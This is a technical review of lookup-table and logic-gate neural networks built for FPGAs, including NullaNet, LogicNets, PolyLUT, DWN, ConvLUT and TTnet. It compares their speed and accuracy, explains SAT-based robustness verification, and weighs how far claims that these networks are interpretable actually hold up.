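*NullaNet* (2018) turns each neuron into logic gates so that chips don't spend time and energy fetching weights from memory. According to *Efficient Compilation and Mapping of Fixed Function Combinational Logic* (2022), the method suits neurons with tens to hundreds of inputs, which have too many input combinations to enumerate. NullaNet leaves the output undefined for some of these combinations, and logic synthesis fills in whichever values make the circuit smaller. The resulting circuit only approximates the original network, as *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) points out.

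*LogicNets* keeps the number of inputs small enough to store the whole table. Its target is hundreds of millions of answers per second, each in under a microsecond.

A table of a given size takes the same amount of hardware whatever calculation produced it. *PolyLUT* (Andronic and Constantinides, 2023) therefore replaces the weighted sum in each unit with a polynomial, which can multiply inputs together. The abstract calls this "hiding the polynomial evaluation inside the LUTs". For example, x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 is 1 exactly when two binary inputs differ, so one unit can compute XOR. Because each unit can do more, the network needs fewer layers, which shortens the delay. NeuraLUT puts a small neural network in each table, and its successor, NeuraLUT-Assemble, joins such tables into trees that can take more inputs than a single table.

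These changes could make the tables harder to read, because a polynomial or a small network can compute parity, which a single weighted sum can't.

They also worked well for speed. *ExitLUT* (Cassidy, Andronic and Constantinides, 2026) compares its network with published results for others on identifying particle jets at CERN and reading handwritten digits.

| Task | Network | Accuracy | LUTs | Delay |
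|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jets | LogicNets | 71.8% | 37,931 | 13 ns |
| Jets | NeuraLUT | 75.0% | 92,357 | 14 ns |
| Jets | NeuraLUT-Assemble | 75.0% | 8,539 | 5.7 ns |
| Jets | ExitLUT | 74.8% | 8,597 | 3.0 ns on average |
| MNIST | DWN | 97.8% | 2,092 | 9.2 ns |
| MNIST | NeuraLUT-Assemble | 97.9% | 5,070 | 2.1 ns |
| MNIST | ExitLUT | 97.8% | 5,107 | 1.5 ns on average |

Light travels about 45 centimetres in 1.5 nanoseconds. The delays cover only the network's own circuit, not the time needed to load a picture onto the chip.

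ExitLUT gains its extra speed by classifying easy inputs before they pass through the whole network. At several exit points, extra tables output one yes-or-no flag for each class, and the first flag to come on decides the answer. If two come on together, the class with the lower number wins. The exits add less than 1% to the number of LUTs, but a reader would have much more to check, because each exit is a separate classifier and the input determines which one gives the answer.

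### Training tables directly

The networks described so far are trained with ordinary weights, which are then converted to tables or gates. Researchers can also train the tables directly.

Differentiable logic-gate networks, introduced in 2022, do this with two-input units, whose tables have only four rows. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes the training, in which each unit stores 16 adjustable numbers, one for each possible gate, and computes a weighted mixture of all 16 gates. Ordinary gates accept only 0 and 1, so the mixture uses smooth versions (AND becomes a × b, for example). After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

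A differentiable weightless network (DWN) extends the idea to larger tables and also learns which signals each table reads. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) treats logic-gate networks as the two-input case of a DWN. *Differentiable Weightless Neural Networks* (2024) highlights results on energy, circuit area and accuracy. A DWN's circuit is up to 310 times smaller than a logic-gate network's. Its energy use multiplied by its delay is on average 2,522 times lower than for FINN, a platform that runs binary neural networks on FPGAs.

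Two-input gates suit FPGAs less well, because each LUT can hold a six-input function. Software has to pack several gates into each LUT, and the wiring can become a problem in large networks. Andronic and colleagues report that the DWN team couldn't fit their larger two-input networks on an FPGA, and suggest that such networks are better suited to custom chips. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) avoids the packing by training six-input tables directly.

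ConvLUT brings the NeuraLUT approach to photographs. These are its results on CIFAR-10, along with those of other networks.

| Network | Accuracy | Size | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWN | 57.4% | 16,700 LUTs | not reported |
| Convolutional logic gates, medium | 71.0% | 3 million gates | 9 ns |
| ConvLUT, small | 70.8% | 290,715 LUTs | 9 ns |
| Convolutional logic gates, larger | 80.2% | 16 million gates | 24 ns |
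| ConvLUT, large | 80.1% | 2.1 million LUTs | 32 ns |
| FINN | 80.1% | 46,253 LUTs | 283,000 ns |

(The gate counts are theoretical and leave out the final vote.)

The large ConvLUT is more than 8,800 times faster than FINN at the same accuracy, but it uses 46 times as many LUTs and fills 84% of a very large FPGA. The small version has about 5,000 different tables, counting each table that repeats across the image only once. Each table has eight input bits, most of which are digits of two-digit binary numbers passed between layers. A literal in one of the formulas would therefore mean something like "the second digit of signal 312 is 1".

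### Who claims interpretability?

Neither *ExitLUT* nor *ConvLUT* claims to be interpretable, so the difficulty of reading these networks isn't a failure on their own terms.

Suh and Jha claim interpretability in their November 2026 paper on distillation, in which a logic network learns to imitate an ordinary neural network. They write that the distilled network "retains the interpretability" of a logic network trained in the usual way, because the ordinary network plays no part after training.

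This treats interpretability as a property of the architecture, regardless of model size. On heart disease data, the best distilled network raised accuracy from 79.7% to 86.6%, but it needs 210 operations, compared with 78 for the original. The distilled network could well be harder to read, but Suh and Jha didn't test that.

The evidence about interpretation is a single worked example, a network that predicts hepatitis C from blood tests. For one patient, it gives 8 votes for disease and 7 for healthy. Suh and Jha trace the disease votes back to the inputs and conclude that the network classifies the patient as ill because of three liver enzyme levels: ALP above 40.62, AST below 55.09, and GGT below 36.33.

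The trace is easy to follow, but it leaves out the seven votes for healthy. One vote fewer for disease would have made a tie, so a reader needs to see both sides to understand the decision. The cut-off for GGT also changes from 36.22 to 36.33 from one sentence to the next. A doctor might ask why low AST and GGT count towards disease, since liver damage usually raises both. Suh and Jha don't discuss this, but an advantage of readable conditions is that they let a doctor ask such questions.

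The example is also favourable, because this network has 22 operations, the fewest of the five trained on the hepatitis data. The most accurate has 61, and the one trained without distillation has 161.

Other researchers have assumed, without testing it, that logic gates are readable. In an appendix to the February 2023 version of the TTnet paper, Benamira and colleagues include a logic-gate network in their comparison of interpretable models. They acknowledge that nobody had studied its interpretation, but consider it suitable.

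### Proofs that nobody has to read

Formal verification, in which a computer proves things about a network, works even if nobody understands the circuit.

The usual property to prove is robustness, meaning that no small change to a picture can change the network's answer. To check it, a program writes the truth tables and the final vote as one large CNF formula, then adds the conditions that every pixel stays within a set distance of its original brightness and that the answer is different. A logic solver, called a SAT solver, searches for an input that satisfies the formula and both conditions. Any input it finds is an altered picture that changes the network's answer. If it proves that none exists, the network is robust for the original picture.

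The pixel filter x0 OR (x2 AND NOT x3) shows how small tables help the solver. Suppose the noise could flip only x3. If x0 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x3, so the solver can ignore x3 here. If x0 is 0 and x2 is 1, the output is the opposite of x3, so the solver has to consider both values. A program can work out these effects in advance for every small table.

#### 0.06 seconds against 96

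Benamira and colleagues compared TTnet with α-β-CROWN, a general verifier that won the 2021 Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The February 2023 version and the 2024 conference paper both report the results.

| | α-β-CROWN on ordinary networks | SAT solver on TTnet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average time | 96 s | 0.06 s |
| MNIST, checks that ran out of time | 13% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, average time | 175 s | 0.14 s |
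| CIFAR-10, checks that ran out of time | 27% | 0% |

The two methods checked different networks. α-β-CROWN verified the competition's networks, while the SAT solver verified TTnets with nine-input tables, at the same noise levels. Benamira and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct. It shows that being free to choose the network makes much faster proofs possible, but not that SAT solvers are better verifiers. The figures are also old, since the competition had reached its sixth edition by 2025. The 2024 abstract gives the times as about 10 milliseconds against 100 seconds, a factor of 10,000, but the times in the results table differ by a factor of 1,600.

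A comparison with binary neural networks, which a SAT solver can also check, is fairer because both kinds of network used the same training set-up and image preparation. "Proved" is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and would still classify correctly under any allowed noise. Brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Data and maximum noise | TTnet: accuracy | TTnet: proved | Binary network: accuracy | Binary network: proved |
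|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.3% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 91.7% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.4% | 66.2% | 96.4% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.2% | 32.3% | 47.4% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.1% | 21.1% | 35.0% | 22.6% |

TTnet was faster than the binary network in all four settings. More of its answers were provably robust when the noise was low, but fewer were when the noise was stronger.

Some of the robustness comes from how the pictures are prepared rather than from the tables. In training on MNIST, the program rounds each pixel's brightness to a multiple of 0.61, so a black pixel with the maximum noise of 0.3 still rounds to black. Most pixels in handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white, but photographs have many intermediate shades, which probably helps explain the much weaker results on CIFAR-10.

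The networks with fast proofs are less accurate, which makes the proofs less useful. The TTnet verified for low noise classifies fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly even without noise. A TTnet built for accuracy and compactness reaches 70.8%, and a binary network in the same paper's tables reaches 91%.

#### Knowing what to ask

An auditor could use a fairness check like that of Kresse and colleagues to ask whether two people who differ only in race could ever get different answers. But an auditor who didn't think to ask about country of birth wouldn't learn that a model subtracts a point from people born in Mexico, which anyone who read that rule would notice.

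The proof also depends on the software being correct. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes 100 networks with known answers because verifiers may contain bugs. SAT solvers avoid one source of error, rounding, because they use exact logic.

### How the claims for TTnet changed

The 2022 version of the TTnet paper was about verification. The February 2023 version adds "Interpretable" to the title and lists three problems that TTnet is supposed to solve: interpretability, verification and conversion into logic gates. It reports measured times and proved accuracies for verification. For interpretability, it displays the Adult rules, reports accuracy and gate counts, and shows how people can edit the rules.

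In the title, abstract and main text of their 2024 paper, Benamira and colleagues claim scalability, compactness and verification, but not interpretability. They still use the census data, but only to compare accuracy and the number of gates. They don't discuss the earlier claim or explain the difference.

The wider research group continued to work on interpretability. It is the main subject of the 2023 TT-rules papers, which share several authors with the TTnet papers, and of TT-SPARSE in 2026. The claim of interpretability now concerns models of spreadsheet data, where the inputs usually have names.

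### Where the aims agree and conflict

Units with few inputs help both people who want fast circuits and people who want readable rules. Andronic and colleagues describe four to six inputs as practical on an FPGA, and TT-SPARSE also stops at six. Sparse wiring takes up less of the chip and gives a reader fewer conditions to follow. Earlier designs fixed the sparse connections in advance, and their results depended heavily on the random seed. Andronic, Li and Constantinides (2025) address this weakness in a later version of PolyLUT. Learning which connections to keep should help readers too, because a formula about relevant inputs is more likely to make sense. Don't-cares can both shorten formulas and shrink circuits.

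Interpretability and efficient inference conflict over how complicated a table should be. Every six-input table uses one LUT, whatever function it holds, so a hardware designer wants each table to do as much as possible. *FPGN* (2026) criticises LUT designs that explore only a "negligible fraction" of the functions a table can hold. A reader would prefer tables from that fraction, because most others have no short formula. Larger tables can also reduce the number of layers, but their formulas are longer.

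Interpretability and efficient inference also conflict over shared gates and names, because synthesis shares gates to save space whether or not the shared signals mean anything to a reader.

Hardware designers can also accept errors that would spoil an explanation. In another experiment, Cassidy and colleagues replaced the calculation that decides when a network should stop early with a small network of tables. The decision then took 12 clock cycles instead of 180, and overall accuracy fell only from 98.88% to 98.87%. But the tables disagreed with the original calculation on 3.5% of test pictures, so an auditor who used them to explain the original would be wrong about those pictures.

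The evidence for efficient inference comes from measurements that other teams can repeat. Small tables have cut delays from hundreds of microseconds to tens of nanoseconds in networks far too large to read. There is also good evidence that the tables help with verification, though mostly for networks with modest accuracy. However, difficult tasks require large chips, and on photographs these networks are less accurate than the best ordinary ones.

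Supporters of interpretability can reply that it shouldn't be judged by the fastest networks, since nobody designed those for readers. When Soegeng and colleagues aimed for short rules, some of their models fitted in a few lines and had named inputs. The limit on inputs also makes exact formulas possible. However, the generalised linear rule model needs no truth tables, and its rules were often even shorter.
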